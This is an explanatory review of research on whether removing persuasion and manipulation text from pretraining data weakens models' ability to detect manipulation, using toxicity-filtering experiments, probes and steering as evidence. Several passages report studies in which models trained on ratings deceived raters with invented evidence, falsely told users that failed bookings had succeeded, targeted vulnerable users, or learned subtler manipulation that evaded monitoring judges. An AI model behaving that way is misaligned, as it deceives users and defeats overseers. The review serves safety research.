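# Whether filtering persuasion knowledge weakens AI detection of manipulation

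## What does it mean to filter persuasion knowledge, and why might detection suffer?

A large language model is a program that produces text, and most of what it can do comes from the text its developers trained it on. Developers can therefore shape a model by choosing its training text. They could remove writing that teaches how people are persuaded and manipulated, in the hope that the model will be worse at manipulating its users and the people who check its work. But developers also want language models to detect manipulation, and a model trained without this writing may be worse at that too.

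### How training works and where a filter acts

Training begins with pretraining, the longest stage, in which a model learns to predict text from a very large collection. It picks up grammar, facts, and whatever the collection shows about how people persuade one another. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as questions paired with good answers. Many developers then train on human ratings. In the usual procedure, which Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) describe in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, developers collect people's judgements of a model's outputs, train a second model (the reward model) to imitate those judgements, and adjust the first model until its outputs score higher.

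Pretraining data filtering happens before any of this. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Anthropic tested it on text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They scored every document for harmfulness with an automatic classifier, dropped the documents above a threshold and trained a new model from scratch on the rest. They also trained a second model on the unfiltered collection, with the same number of examples, so that the missing text was the main difference between the two. At their chosen threshold, accuracy on multiple-choice questions about hazardous topics fell from 33.7% for the unfiltered model to 30.8% for the filtered one, where guessing gives 25%. Filtering therefore removed only about a third of the unfiltered model's accuracy above guessing, so a filtered model can still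 have much of the knowledge that the filter targets.

Persuasion knowledge is what a model has learned about how people are persuaded. It includes descriptions of how persuasion works, like those in a psychology textbook, and skill at persuading, which a model could pick up from sales scripts or fraudulent emails without learning any theory of why they work.

### Persuasion and manipulation

Persuasion here means any attempt, honest or not, to change what someone believes or does by communicating with them. Manipulation is persuasion that works by deceiving people, hiding its aim or exploiting their weaknesses. In *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024) similarly distinguish persuasion by relevant facts and sound reasons from persuasion that exploits cognitive biases or misrepresents information. In *The Hidden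 Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) put more weight on concealment, where the persuader has an aim that the person has not agreed to and has no reason to suspect. The distinction also has legal force. The EU's AI Act prohibits systems whose manipulative or deceptive techniques both impair people's ability to make decisions and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm, as Kong (2025) notes in *Persuasion and Safety in the Era of Generative AI*.

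Suppose a heating engineer wants a customer to book a boiler service. An honest message might read: "Your last service was three years ago, and the maker recommends one a year. I charge £90, and other firms nearby do it too." A manipulative message could urge the same thing: "A family near you didn't wake up last week. If you love your kids, you'll book tonight. I have one slot left." The engineer made up the family, and he has no bookings.

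Nothing in the second message proves either lie. A reader becomes suspicious because fear, guilt and time pressure are familiar tools, and someone who had never encountered them would have less reason to suspect the message. Real cases are also more mixed than these two messages. El-Sayed and colleagues describe a fitness coach who cites the proven health benefits of exercise while shaming the client's body, and they concede that the distinction is hard to sustain in practice. Anyone who builds a filter for manipulative text, or a test of whether a model can recognise it, has to judge what counts as manipulative.

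### Why remove persuasion knowledge?

The case for filtering starts with the weaknesses of ratings. People who rate answers are short of time and make predictable mistakes, and a model can win approval by exploiting those mistakes. This rater exploitation needs no ill intent. Wen and colleagues had people judge, within three minutes, a model's answers to questions about long passages. After the researchers trained the model against a reward model built from public votes on chatbot answers, approval rose by 9.4 percentage points while correctness barely changed. On questions the model got wrong both before and after this training, raters accepted 46.7% of the wrong answers before it and 70.2% after. The model had learned to cherry-pick evidence and sometimes to make it up.

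Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a chatbot on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. It learned to tell users that failed bookings had gone through. In a therapy-like setting where only 2% of users were susceptible, it learned to identify those users and encourage their harmful impulses, while behaving properly with everyone else.

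How much there is to exploit depends on the raters. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined three large sets of human preferences for one weakness, a liking for answers that agree with the user. Preferred answers were more agreeable than the alternative more often than they were less agreeable, by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points in the three sets. The gap was often largest where agreement was appropriate, though on mistaken moral or interpersonal claims it was 23.4 points in one set and slightly negative in another. These results weaken the claim that raters simply reward flattery, but they don't rule out other ways to exploit raters, such as the invented evidence that Wen and colleagues saw.

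In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant made an early argument for keeping knowledge of people away from a powerful system. They imagine asking an AI to design a city's transit system and then checking its plan. An AI with a good model of its checkers may have fitted the plan to their tastes, so a plan that looks good is better evidence of a good plan when the AI knows about transit but little about people. They compare this to a student who crams past exam papers, whose marks reveal less about their grasp of the subject than the marks of a student who studied the material. The research group EleutherAI makes the general point more bluntly in its summary of *Deep Ignorance* (2025), its study of filtering biological-threat text, saying that a model is unlikely to help with a bomb if it does not know how to make one, even if it never refuses.

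Chen and colleagues suggest that future work extend their method to AI research papers that describe effective strategies for deception or sabotage. This might leave models both less capable of such behaviour and less inclined to it. The forum post *Building Safer AI from the Ground Up* proposes removing or rewriting text that shows deception or power-seeking.

Some mathematics helps to show what filtering could buy. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse an idealised form of training on ratings. In it, the trained model gives a response *y* to a prompt *x* with a probability proportional to

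π_base(*y* | *x*) · e^(β*r*(*x*, *y*)),

which is the probability before this training multiplied by a factor that grows with the response's reward *r* and with the strength of training β. Training of this kind reweights what the model already sometimes does. Let *p* be the share of manipulative responses beforehand, and suppose their average factor is *k* times that of the others. The share afterwards is *pk* / (*pk* + 1 − *p*). With *k* = 10, a model that starts at 1% ends at about 9%, while a model that starts at 0.01% ends at about 0.1%. If filtering lowers *p*, ratings have less to amplify.

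That last step is an inference, since Shapira and colleagues study agreement with false beliefs and do not discuss filtering. It may also fail under strong training, where, as they note, a rare response with a very high reward can dominate. Williams and colleagues started from a model that behaved well almost everywhere, and harmful behaviour still appeared within a few rounds. But that model's low starting rate came from safety training, not from a persuasion filter, and nobody has checked whether a model that never learned manipulative tactics would find them as quickly.

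Filtering may not keep the knowledge out. In a conversation published as *Garrabrant and Shah on human modeling in AGI* (Bensinger, 2021), the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objected that a system under human oversight will probably learn about people in order to satisfy its overseers. A model may also work out what was filtered from what remains. In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained small models on data about an invented medical world, after removing every statement of how to cause a harmful outcome. The models could still work backwards from the remaining statements about side effects, and one kind of attack drew out harmful answers 30.6% of the time. Removing the side effects as well brought attack success close to zero, but accuracy on harmless questions dropped from about 73% to 54%. Similarly, a model could work out how to manipulate people from ordinary writing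 about what makes them afraid, loyal or ashamed.

### Why detection might suffer

A detector is any model used to recognise manipulation. It may be a monitor that checks outputs in use, a judge that scores them in training or tests, or a classifier that labels texts. El-Sayed and colleagues' remedies for harmful persuasion include manipulation classifiers built from language models and scalable oversight. Scalable oversight means supervising AI systems on tasks too hard or too numerous for people to check unaided, often with the help of other AI. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) likewise sets out a plan to use AI, rather than people alone, to oversee sufficiently powerful systems.

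If a developer filters a model and then builds detectors from it, the detectors inherit any gap in its knowledge. The knowledge a model would need to write the second boiler message may be much of what it needs to recognise the manipulation when another system writes that message. Experiments on toxic text lend this concern some support, since models that saw less of it in pretraining were worse at recognising it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues report that filtering worked well against biological-threat knowledge, in contrast to its weaker record against toxicity and compliance with harmful requests. Drawing on earlier work, they suggest that a model sometimes has to understand harmful behaviour to resist it. This is indirect support at best, because resisting a behaviour is a different ability from spotting it in someone else's text.

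### Measuring detection

Most detectors give each text a score, and the developer flags everything above a threshold. Take ten messages, five manipulative and five innocent. Say a detector gives the manipulative ones 95, 80, 65, 55 and 30, and the innocent ones 70, 40, 25, 15 and 5. The miss rate is the share of manipulative messages that the detector passes, and the false alarm rate is the share of innocent messages that it flags. Both depend on the threshold:

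| Flag scores above | Miss rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 75 | 60% | 0% |
| 50 | 20% | 20% |
| 28 | 0% | 40% |

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen manipulative message scores above a randomly chosen innocent one. The ten messages make 25 such pairs, and the manipulative message scores higher in 21 of them, so the AUROC is 84%. Guessing gives 50%, and a perfect ranking gives 100%.

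The difference matters when comparing a filtered model with its twin. If the filtered model gave every message half the score above, it would miss all five manipulative messages at a threshold of 50. Its AUROC would still be 84%, and lowering the threshold to 25 would restore the original results. A fall in AUROC means the model has become worse at telling the two kinds of message apart, which changing the threshold can't fix.

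A detector's AUROC on one test also may not carry over to another. Wen and colleagues tried a detection method that had scored 99.3% on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed programs. The method did no better than chance on misleading answers that arose from ordinary training on ratings. Detecting a tactic also doesn't show how well it worked. In conversations between 1,035 people and a chatbot, Shen and colleagues found that the tactics flagged by existing detection methods did not track how much people's beliefs changed.

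### Three claims, and the missing experiment

The worry about detection can mean three things, and evidence for one is easily taken as evidence for another.

The mildest claim is that a filtered model detects manipulation worse than an otherwise identical unfiltered model when both get the same instructions and no further training. A lower AUROC for the filtered model on the same messages would establish this.

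A stronger claim is that the filtered model stays worse at detecting manipulation even after developers train it for that task. Fine-tuning can make a large difference. When Chen and colleagues needed a classifier for their weapons filter, a small fine-tuned model sorted their test documents almost as well as a much larger model working from instructions alone. If a modest set of labelled examples made a filtered model detect manipulation as well as an otherwise identical unfiltered one, the loss would amount to an extra training expense. A gap that remained after both models had the same fine-tuning would be a much stronger reason not to filter.

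The claim that oversight as a whole gets worse matters most in practice, but it does not follow from the other two. A developer could leave detection to a separate, unfiltered model. The filtered model might also attempt less manipulation. If it manipulated users in 4 conversations out of 1,000, a detector that missed 40% of cases would let through an average of 1.6. If an otherwise identical unfiltered model did so in 10, a detector that missed 20% would let through 2. The comparison is harder when detectors also serve as judges during training, because their judgments can change how the model manipulates. Williams and colleagues used model judges to remove problematic conversations before training on the rest, and in some settings the chatbot learned subtler manipulation instead.

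As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published an experiment that filters persuasion text out of pretraining and then measures how well the model detects manipulation. Two recent studies come close. In one, Li and colleagues inserted short verdicts of "safe" or "unsafe" throughout their pretraining text, and the resulting models classified unsafe text better than models that had safety training only after pretraining. That fits the idea that labelled exposure improves detection, but the study covered safety in general and did not isolate persuasion.

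In *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets*, Tang and Khanna (2026) trained finished models to stop lying when their instructions rewarded it. One approach taught the models to answer under this pressure as they would without it. This removed nearly all the deception, but the models also stopped mentioning the pressure in their reasoning, followed harmless instructions less reliably and revealed secrets they were supposed to keep. Tang and Khanna call this context blindness. They avoided most of it by training the models to acknowledge the pressure before answering honestly and to practise harmless uses of instructions, which cut deception from between 50% and 67% to between 1.0% and 2.5%. So removing a bad behaviour can make a model less aware of what prompts it, and how much less depends on the method. However, their models had been through ordinary pretraining,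 and noticing pressure in one's own instructions is quite different from recognising manipulation in a stranger's message. We can therefore estimate a persuasion filter's effect on detection only by analogy, and the closest analogy is toxic text.

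## What happened to toxicity detection when toxic text was filtered out?

Researchers first filtered out toxic text to change what their models write. Toxic text here means rude, insulting, threatening or sexually explicit language. Researchers usually detect it with the Perspective API, a classifier that Google's Jigsaw unit trained on comments from online forums. It scores a text from 0 to 1, estimating the chance that a reader would call the text toxic.

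In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) used these scores to filter C4, a large collection of web pages. They removed every document that scored above 0.2, 0.1 or 0.05, which left 85%, 57% and 22% of the documents, and trained a model of 1.4 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns) on each version. They then gave the models the opening words of toxic web texts and drew 25 continuations of each. The unfiltered model wrote at least one toxic continuation for 87% of these openings, and the most heavily filtered model did so for 41%. The filtered models were also worse at predicting text, especially text by and about marginalised groups.

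Detecting toxic text in a model's output reduced toxicity more than any of the three training filters. Welbl and colleagues left the training text unfiltered and used a second model, fine-tuned to classify toxic comments, to check what the first one wrote. The first model made up to four attempts at each continuation, until one passed. This cut the toxicity figure from 87% to 31%. But the second model had been through ordinary pretraining, so the result doesn't show whether a filtered model could have done the same job.

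### The experiment that raised the worry

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, measured both abilities. They pretrained 28 models of 1.5 billion parameters, varying the age, sources, quality and toxicity of the text. For the toxicity experiments, they used C4 and the Pile, which combines 22 sources, including books, web pages, computer code and court records. They removed documents whose Perspective score exceeded a threshold, and tried five thresholds from 0.95, which catches only the clearest cases, down to 0.3. On C4 they also tried an inverse filter that removed the least toxic documents. Every model trained for the same number of steps, so those trained on filtered data processed as much text as the others, but from a smaller pool.

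Next, Longpre and colleagues fine-tuned each model to detect toxic text, separately on three sets of labelled examples, and tested it on further examples from each. Social Bias Frames covers offensive remarks. Toxigen covers subtle and implicit slights against minorities. DynaHate contains four rounds of hate speech designed to be difficult for detectors, and they tested on the third and fourth. They measured detection by AUROC. To measure toxic generation, they counted how often the models, without fine-tuning, continued a range of prompts in a toxic way.

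The table compares each filtered model with the unfiltered model trained on the same collection. The changes are averages over the tests, given as percentages of the unfiltered model's scores.

| Documents removed | Pile: data left | Pile: detection | Pile: toxic generation | C4: data left | C4: detection | C4: toxic generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.95 | 99.1% | −0.5% | −1.9% | 97.7% | −0.7% | 0.0% |
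| Above 0.9 | 97.4% | −0.9% | −9.2% | 94.9% | −0.9% | −9.0% |
| Above 0.7 | 90.8% | −1.0% | −18.1% | 85.8% | −1.6% | −23.8% |
| Above 0.5 | 80.7% | −1.6% | −26.7% | 75.8% | −1.8% | −35.0% |
| Above 0.3 | 60.1% | −2.7% | −31.1% | 60.8% | −5.2% | −52.1% |
| Below 0.06 (inverse) | not tested | not tested | not tested | 92.2% | +1.4% | +15.6% |

Detection got worse with each stricter threshold in both collections. Toxic generation, which developers want the filter to reduce, fell much further. The inverse filter increased both, and the model trained with it was the best detector in the table. A cruder filter, which drops any document containing a word from a list of obscenities, lowered detection by 1.6% on the Pile and 1.8% on C4, the same amounts as the classifier at a threshold of 0.5.

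Longpre and colleagues concluded that developers should prioritize toxicity detection during pretraining, because they have other ways to curb toxic writing afterward. They added that anyone building a detector should consider the inverse filter.

### How large was the loss?

The percentages are relative and easy to misread as accuracy. At a filtering threshold of 0.3 on the Pile, average AUROC fell from 88.6% to 86.2%. The unfiltered model therefore ranked a toxic text below a harmless one in 11.4% of pairs and the filtered model in 13.8%, about a fifth more often. On C4, filtering at the same threshold raised these ranking errors by two-fifths, from 11.1% to 15.7%.

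The losses also varied widely between test sets. On Toxigen, the strictest filter lowered AUROC by only 0.9 percentage points with both the Pile and C4. On the fourth round of DynaHate, AUROC fell from 84.1% to 81.3% with the Pile and from 84.2% to 75.6% with C4. Perspective detects profanity, insults and threats, so the filter may have left in much of the text that helps a model classify Toxigen's subtler statements. This is a guess, but it would matter for manipulation, which is more often subtle than blatant. A filter that removed only blatant manipulation might barely weaken a model's ability to detect subtle manipulation, but it might also leave much of the model's skill at manipulating.

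A fall in AUROC that looks small can mean that a detector misses many more toxic texts when false alarms have to be rare. As a rough illustration, suppose that a detector's scores for toxic and harmless texts form two bell curves of equal width, and that the developer accepts a 5% false alarm rate. The falls on DynaHate's fourth round would then raise the miss rate from 59% to 65% with the Pile, and from 59% to 75% with C4.

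Fine-tuning did not remove the gap. Each model trained on 10,000 batches of 128 labelled examples, counting repeats, and the models that had seen less toxic text in pretraining were still worse at detecting toxicity. Longpre and colleagues did not test how well their models detect toxicity from instructions alone, but they suspect the pattern would be similar.

The biggest drop, with C4 at a threshold of 0.3, is somewhat doubtful because Longpre and colleagues trained each model only once, as pretraining is expensive. Between thresholds of 0.5 and 0.3, AUROC on DynaHate's fourth round fell by 6.3 points with C4 but by 1.5 points with the Pile, although the filters kept about the same share of each collection. They also report two sets of scores for unfiltered C4, one with the results for toxicity filters and one with the results for some quality filters. The two sets differ by 1.9 points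 on Social Bias Frames and by 1.6 points on DynaHate's third round, which suggests that a change of a point or two on a single test set may be chance. Their averages are almost the same, at 88.9% and 88.8%, so the steady decline of the average across five thresholds in two collections is better evidence than any single figure.

### Was the missing toxic text to blame?

A filter set at 0.3 discards about 40% of the collection. Perhaps any model trained on a smaller and less varied pool would detect toxicity less well. Removing the same number of documents at random would test this directly. Longpre and colleagues did not do that, but some of their other models provide indirect evidence.

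Shrinking the pool of training data does not always hurt toxicity detection. One group of models was trained on data selected by a quality filter, which scores documents by their resemblance to Wikipedia, books and a few selected websites. The strictest setting left only 45.6% of C4, yet detection improved by 1.8%. Average AUROC was even slightly higher than with the inverse toxicity filter.

That comparison is less decisive than it looks, because the two filters remove very different text. A quality filter removes the least useful pages, while a toxicity filter removes some of the best. In both collections, documents with high toxicity scores had higher quality scores than those with low toxicity scores, and were much longer than average. Books account for much of this, since they combine careful prose with strong language and sex.

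The benefit of quality filtering may not extend to larger models either. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) trained models of several sizes on a small pool of web text and on five filtered versions of it. The unfiltered pool caught up sooner with larger models and eventually beat all five filtered versions. The study measured text prediction, not toxicity detection, but the result makes it risky to assume that discarded text would have been useless to a bigger model.

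Removing whole sources from the Pile allows a comparison at more similar dataset sizes. Removing code and mathematics left 80.9% of the data and raised detection by 0.2%. The toxicity filter at 0.5 left 80.7% and lowered detection by 1.6%, so the kind of text removed mattered more here than the amount. Removing some other sources also lowered detection. It fell by 1.3% without the books, which made up 6.9% of the data, and by 1.9% without the pages from Common Crawl, a general web archive, which made up 26.9%.

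Longpre and colleagues point out that books and web pages contain the most toxic text, which fits the idea that detection depends on exposure. But these sources are also the most valuable for tasks unrelated to toxicity. Question answering performance fell by 2.7% without books and 4.8% without Common Crawl, but only 0.1% without code and mathematics. Across the nine models that each lacked one source, the changes in question answering and toxicity detection had a correlation of about 0.89. Filtering toxic text out of C4 also reduced question answering performance, by 2.0% at a threshold of 0.5 and 2.7% at 0.3. Much of the decline in toxicity detection could therefore reflect a decline in general language ability.

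How much a persuasion filter would weaken detection of manipulation depends largely on which explanation is right. If toxicity filters hurt detection by removing varied, well-written prose, a developer could remove persuasion text and make up the loss with other good writing. But if a model has to see toxic text to recognise it well, other writing couldn't replace it, and a persuasion filter would probably weaken detection in a similar way.

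Two other studies complicate the general explanation. *Dolma* (2024), which describes an open pretraining collection, compared a light filter for hateful and sexual content with a strict one. The strict filter removed roughly 30% of the text, but models with 1.2 billion parameters generally performed better when trained on what remained. So strict filtering does not have to hurt general performance, though this study did not test toxicity detection.

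The other study, *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026), includes the control that Longpre and colleagues lacked. It used a small training collection in which 3.39% of sentences were toxic or hateful. Removing those sentences made the model slightly worse overall and much less biased. Removing the same number of harmless sentences made it just as much worse overall but did not reduce bias as much. So the smaller collection accounted for the general loss, and the missing toxic text accounted for the greater reduction in bias. Either factor could affect toxicity detection, and testing detection on the same models would show which does.

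### What other experiments found

Researchers have also tested the effect of adding toxic text. *FBERT* (2021), a version of the language model BERT with further training on offensive text, scored over 23% higher than ordinary BERT on one test of hate speech detection. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that toxicity detection improved steadily as they added posts from the forum 4chan to a fixed amount of clean text. Because the amount of clean text stayed the same, a shrinking pool of training text can't explain the result. But forum posts also differ from web pages in other ways, such as slang and short, argumentative replies, and a model could benefit from those too.

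Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, took a model of about 1 billion parameters that had nearly finished pretraining on text filtered for toxicity. One copy finished training on the remaining text unchanged. For a second copy, they replaced some of the remaining documents with harmless sentences from Reddit. A third copy got both the harmless sentences and toxic ones. They then trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to tell toxic comments from harmless ones.

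The copy of the model trained without any Reddit text was the worst at detecting toxicity. Adding harmless Reddit sentences didn't improve detection, but adding toxic ones did. In a further test, detection improved with more toxic text. Wang and colleagues repeated the main experiment three times with different data, which makes it more reliable than most of the evidence here.

This is the best reason to think that toxic text itself teaches something about detecting toxicity, but it has limits. The third copy received about twice as much Reddit text as the second, so the comparison is not perfectly even. The toxic text also arrived at the end of pretraining, when it may have an unusually strong influence. Finally, a linear probe tests what a model already represents, whereas Longpre and colleagues fine-tuned the whole model. A gap found with a probe might shrink under full fine-tuning.

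A few months before Longpre and colleagues published their results, however, Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues (2023) reported in *Adding Instructions during Pretraining* that filtering did not harm detection. They replaced the most toxic 4.14% of their training text with harmless text, keeping the pool the same size. They tested detection by putting 32 labelled examples in the model's prompt, without fine-tuning. Averaged over four pairs of models, AUROC was 2.5% higher with the filter than without it.

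However, the unfiltered models scored between 50.0% and 53.8%, barely better than guessing, so they had almost no ability for the filter to remove. The same problem affects a result that seems to support Longpre and colleagues. When Prabhumoye and colleagues removed toxic documents from a small model's training text without replacing them, detection fell by 8%. Their other unfiltered models of that size scored close to 50%. An 8% fall from there would leave a model doing worse than guessing, which looks more like noise than lost knowledge.

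The result from their largest pair of models, with 8.3 billion parameters, is harder to dismiss. AUROC was 54.7% for the model trained on unfiltered text and 61.0% for the one trained on filtered text. Even the better model is a poor detector, and the comparison rests on one model of each kind. Still, this is the only result here from models much larger than those of Longpre and colleagues, and it conflicts with theirs. The light filter may partly explain the difference, since the same threshold of 0.5 removed about a fifth of the Pile and a quarter of C4 in the later study.

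A newer experiment bears less directly on the question. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) pretrained models of 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens (word fragments). They trained one model only on text that an automatic judge had rated safe, which amounts to full filtering. For others, they added harmful material rewritten to explain its dangers and examples of refusing harmful requests. They introduced both either from the start or after 20% or 60% of training.

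Under ordinary sampling, the model that saw only safe text was the most likely to comply with harmful prompts straight after pretraining. Linear probes also separated safe from harmful text more cleanly when the rewritten material was introduced earlier. Both findings fit the view that a model needs some exposure to harmful material to handle it well. But Sam and colleagues did not train a comparison model on the harmful text in its original form. The separation was also clearest in models whose training text marked harmful passages, and these markers work much like labelled examples. The experiment is therefore better evidence about the benefit of explained and labelled material than about the harm of filtering.

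No published study appears to have repeated the removal experiment of Longpre and colleagues on a larger model. Later papers tend to cite the result, as *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025) does in its survey of earlier work, and the closest experiments to a replication used models of 1 to 2 billion parameters. Leading models in 2026 are far larger, and the loss in toxicity detection could shrink or grow with size. It could shrink because a larger model may learn enough from the few toxic passages that slip past a filter. But Longpre and colleagues found that another property of the training text, its age, mattered more in larger models. For each year between the pretraining text and the test, their models of 1.5 billion parameters lost an average of 0.41 points, even after fine-tuning, while models of 20 million parameters lost only 0.08.

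## Why does filtering a kind of text make it harder to recognise, and when does it not?

Longpre and colleagues found that models trained on less toxic text were worse at detecting toxicity. In a later experiment, models trained on data filtered to remove medical text could still recognise such text almost as well as models trained on unfiltered data. These results are compatible because recognising toxic text and recognising medical text are different tasks. The explanations researchers have offered for the two results both depend on how a model represents things it has rarely seen.

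### Why rare concepts get crowded

A language model turns each token it reads into a list of numbers called activations. We can treat a list of 1,000 numbers as a point in a space with 1,000 dimensions, and many concepts seem to correspond to directions in that space. If rudeness has a direction, the activations for a rude text lie further along it than those for a polite text. Researchers call a concept with such a direction a feature, and fitting a linear probe means searching for that direction.

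Models seem to need far more features than they have dimensions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) showed with small networks that a model can fit the extra features in by giving them overlapping directions, which researchers call superposition. The overlap causes interference, meaning that a text containing one feature also produces a weaker signal for every other feature whose direction overlaps with it.

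*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) explains why rare features are likely to overlap the most. Overlap does the most damage when two features occur together, which happens with probability *p*² if each occurs independently with probability *p*. The benefit of representing a feature is proportional to *p*. Making two features 100 times rarer therefore cuts the benefit of representing each one by a factor of 100 but cuts the damage from their coinciding by a factor of 10,000, so training puts little pressure on the model to keep them apart.

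Li and colleagues, who ran the experiment with posts from 4chan, wanted to know how crowded a single feature is. They defined the entanglement of feature *i* as

E_i = max_{j≠i} |v_i · v_j|,

where each *v* is a feature's direction, scaled to length 1. The product of two such directions is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they coincide and 0 if they are at right angles. Entanglement is therefore a feature's overlap with its nearest rival. The absolute value is there because a feature that points in exactly the opposite direction is just as hard to separate.

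When there are more features than dimensions, one feature can have a clear direction only if others are more crowded. For example, three features in two dimensions each have an entanglement of 0.5 if their lines are spread evenly, 60° apart. If one feature is instead at 80° to both of the others, those two are only 20° apart. Its entanglement falls to 0.17, while theirs rises to 0.94.

Suppose the two crowded features are rudeness and informality. An informal text pushes the activations almost as far along the rudeness direction as a rude text does. A probe could use a different direction that informality doesn't affect, but it would pick up only about a third of the rudeness signal. Other variation between texts could then easily mask that signal.

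### Does rarity cause entanglement?

To test this, Li and colleagues built a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, with only four dimensions. Its training text used four symbols, which three rules arranged in repeating cycles. Each rule produced four distinct sequences. The researchers treated each sequence as a feature, so the network had to fit 12 features into four dimensions. However it arranged them, some pair had to overlap by at least √((12 − 4) / (11 × 4)), or about 0.43.

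They then made one rule rarer than the others, by varying amounts, and trained ten networks on each mixture. The common rules' features had an average entanglement of about 0.8. The rare rule's features were more entangled, but their entanglement fell sharply toward that average as the rule became more common.

Only the mixture changed, so this is good evidence that rarity causes entanglement in such a network. It is weaker evidence about detection, because Li and colleagues measured the directions of the features, not how well the network could recognise the rare rule. A network with 12 features is also very different from a language model, whose number of features is unknown.

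The experiment with 4chan posts was a more realistic test. Li and colleagues trained versions of Olmo-1B, an open model with about 1 billion parameters, on C4 plus enough 4chan posts to make up 0%, 5%, 10%, 15%, 20% or 25% of the total. They trained two models on each mixture. To test detection, they showed each model four labelled examples and asked whether statements from the Toxigen dataset were toxic.

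Better general ability may have been a factor in Longpre and colleagues' results, but it is unlikely to explain why detection improved as the share of 4chan posts rose. Average accuracy on eight ordinary tests of reasoning and knowledge stayed between 51% and 52% at every share.

However, Li and colleagues added toxic text rather than removing it, so the total grew from 20.1 billion to 25.7 billion tokens, and the models with the most toxic text also had the most training. They compared models at equal numbers of tokens only on a test of general knowledge, where scores ranged from 31.2% to 32.8%, and not on detection. The extra training alone probably doesn't explain the better detection, since extra harmless Reddit text did not improve detection in the experiment by Wang and colleagues. But we can't tell from adding 4chan posts to C4 how much a filter would weaken detection. C4 itself contains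 some toxic text, so even the model trained without 4chan had seen some.

### Is toxicity less entangled in the larger models?

Li and colleagues looked inside two of the models, one trained without 4chan and one with 25%. Each model has 384 attention heads, components that carry information from one part of a text to another. The researchers fitted a linear probe to every head using most of 8,960 labelled statements from Toxigen, then tested it on the rest. On average, the probes were 0.67 to 1.18 percentage points more accurate in the model trained with 4chan (95% confidence interval, *p* = 0.0002).

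The average gain was small, about one point, but it was uneven. The model trained on 4chan had more heads with especially accurate probes, which a detector could rely on. A difference in vocabulary also suggests that this model recognised toxicity better. Li and colleagues found the direction that best separated toxic from harmless comments in each model and listed the 50 tokens closest to it. About 11 were toxic in the model trained on 4chan, compared with about 6 in the other.

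The *p*-value makes the result look more conclusive than it is, because heads in the same network develop together and the 384 heads are therefore not 384 independent experiments. The interval describes the difference between these two models, and another pair trained on the same mixtures might differ by more or less.

Sam and colleagues found that introducing rewritten harmful material earlier also helped only slightly unless the training text marked harmful passages. Some of the gain may come from the amount of material rather than the timing, because the models that saw it earlier also saw more of it in total.

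Li and colleagues inferred entanglement in Olmo-1B from the probes rather than measuring it. A probe could improve for other reasons, such as a stronger signal in a direction still shared with other features. This weakness is common in the field. Arora et al. (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, note that the evidence for explanations based on superposition ranges from studies of models with known features to indirect measurements in trained networks.

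Steering, which pushes a model's activations along a chosen direction while it writes, offers another indirect test. Here the push is away from toxicity. If the toxicity direction overlaps with many other features, the push should disturb them too, and the model should get worse at predicting ordinary text. Li and colleagues steered models whose training data contained either no 4chan posts or 10% 4chan posts, and measured the toxicity of their responses to two sets of prompts. Toxicity is scored from 0 to 100, and a lower prediction error is better.

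| 4chan share | Steering | Toxicity, Toxigen prompts | Toxicity, Real Toxicity Prompts | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| 0% | Weak | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| 0% | Medium | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 |
| 0% | Strong | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% | None | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| 10% | Weak | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| 10% | Medium | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| 10% | Strong | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

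Weak steering raised prediction error by 0.03 in both models. On the Toxigen prompts, it cut toxicity by 33 points in the model trained on 4chan data but by only 5 points in the one trained without it. We would expect this if toxicity had a cleaner direction in the first model. The difference between the models was also much larger than in the probe results.

The results with stronger steering fit the explanation less well. Medium steering of the 4chan model and strong steering of the other model led to similar prediction errors, 2.85 and 2.88. At these settings, the 4chan model was still far less toxic on the Toxigen prompts, but slightly more toxic on the other set. Steering also worked best at a 4chan share of 10% and less well beyond that, while detection kept improving up to 25%. If a cleaner direction fully explained the results, steering and detection should have improved together.

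### How rare is too rare?

A study of how models represent facts gives separate evidence that rarity affects a model's representations. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) studied 25 kinds of fact, such as the capitals of countries, in three models with public training text. For each kind, they looked for a single linear formula that turns the model's activations for the subject (France) into those for the answer (Paris). They tested the formula by using it to edit the activations and checking whether the model's answer changed as intended.

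The edits worked more reliably when subjects and answers had appeared together more often in training, with a correlation of 0.82. They nearly always worked above about 1,000 joint appearances for a model with 7 billion parameters, 2,000 for one with 6 billion and 4,000 for one with 1 billion. It made no difference whether the appearances came early or late in training.

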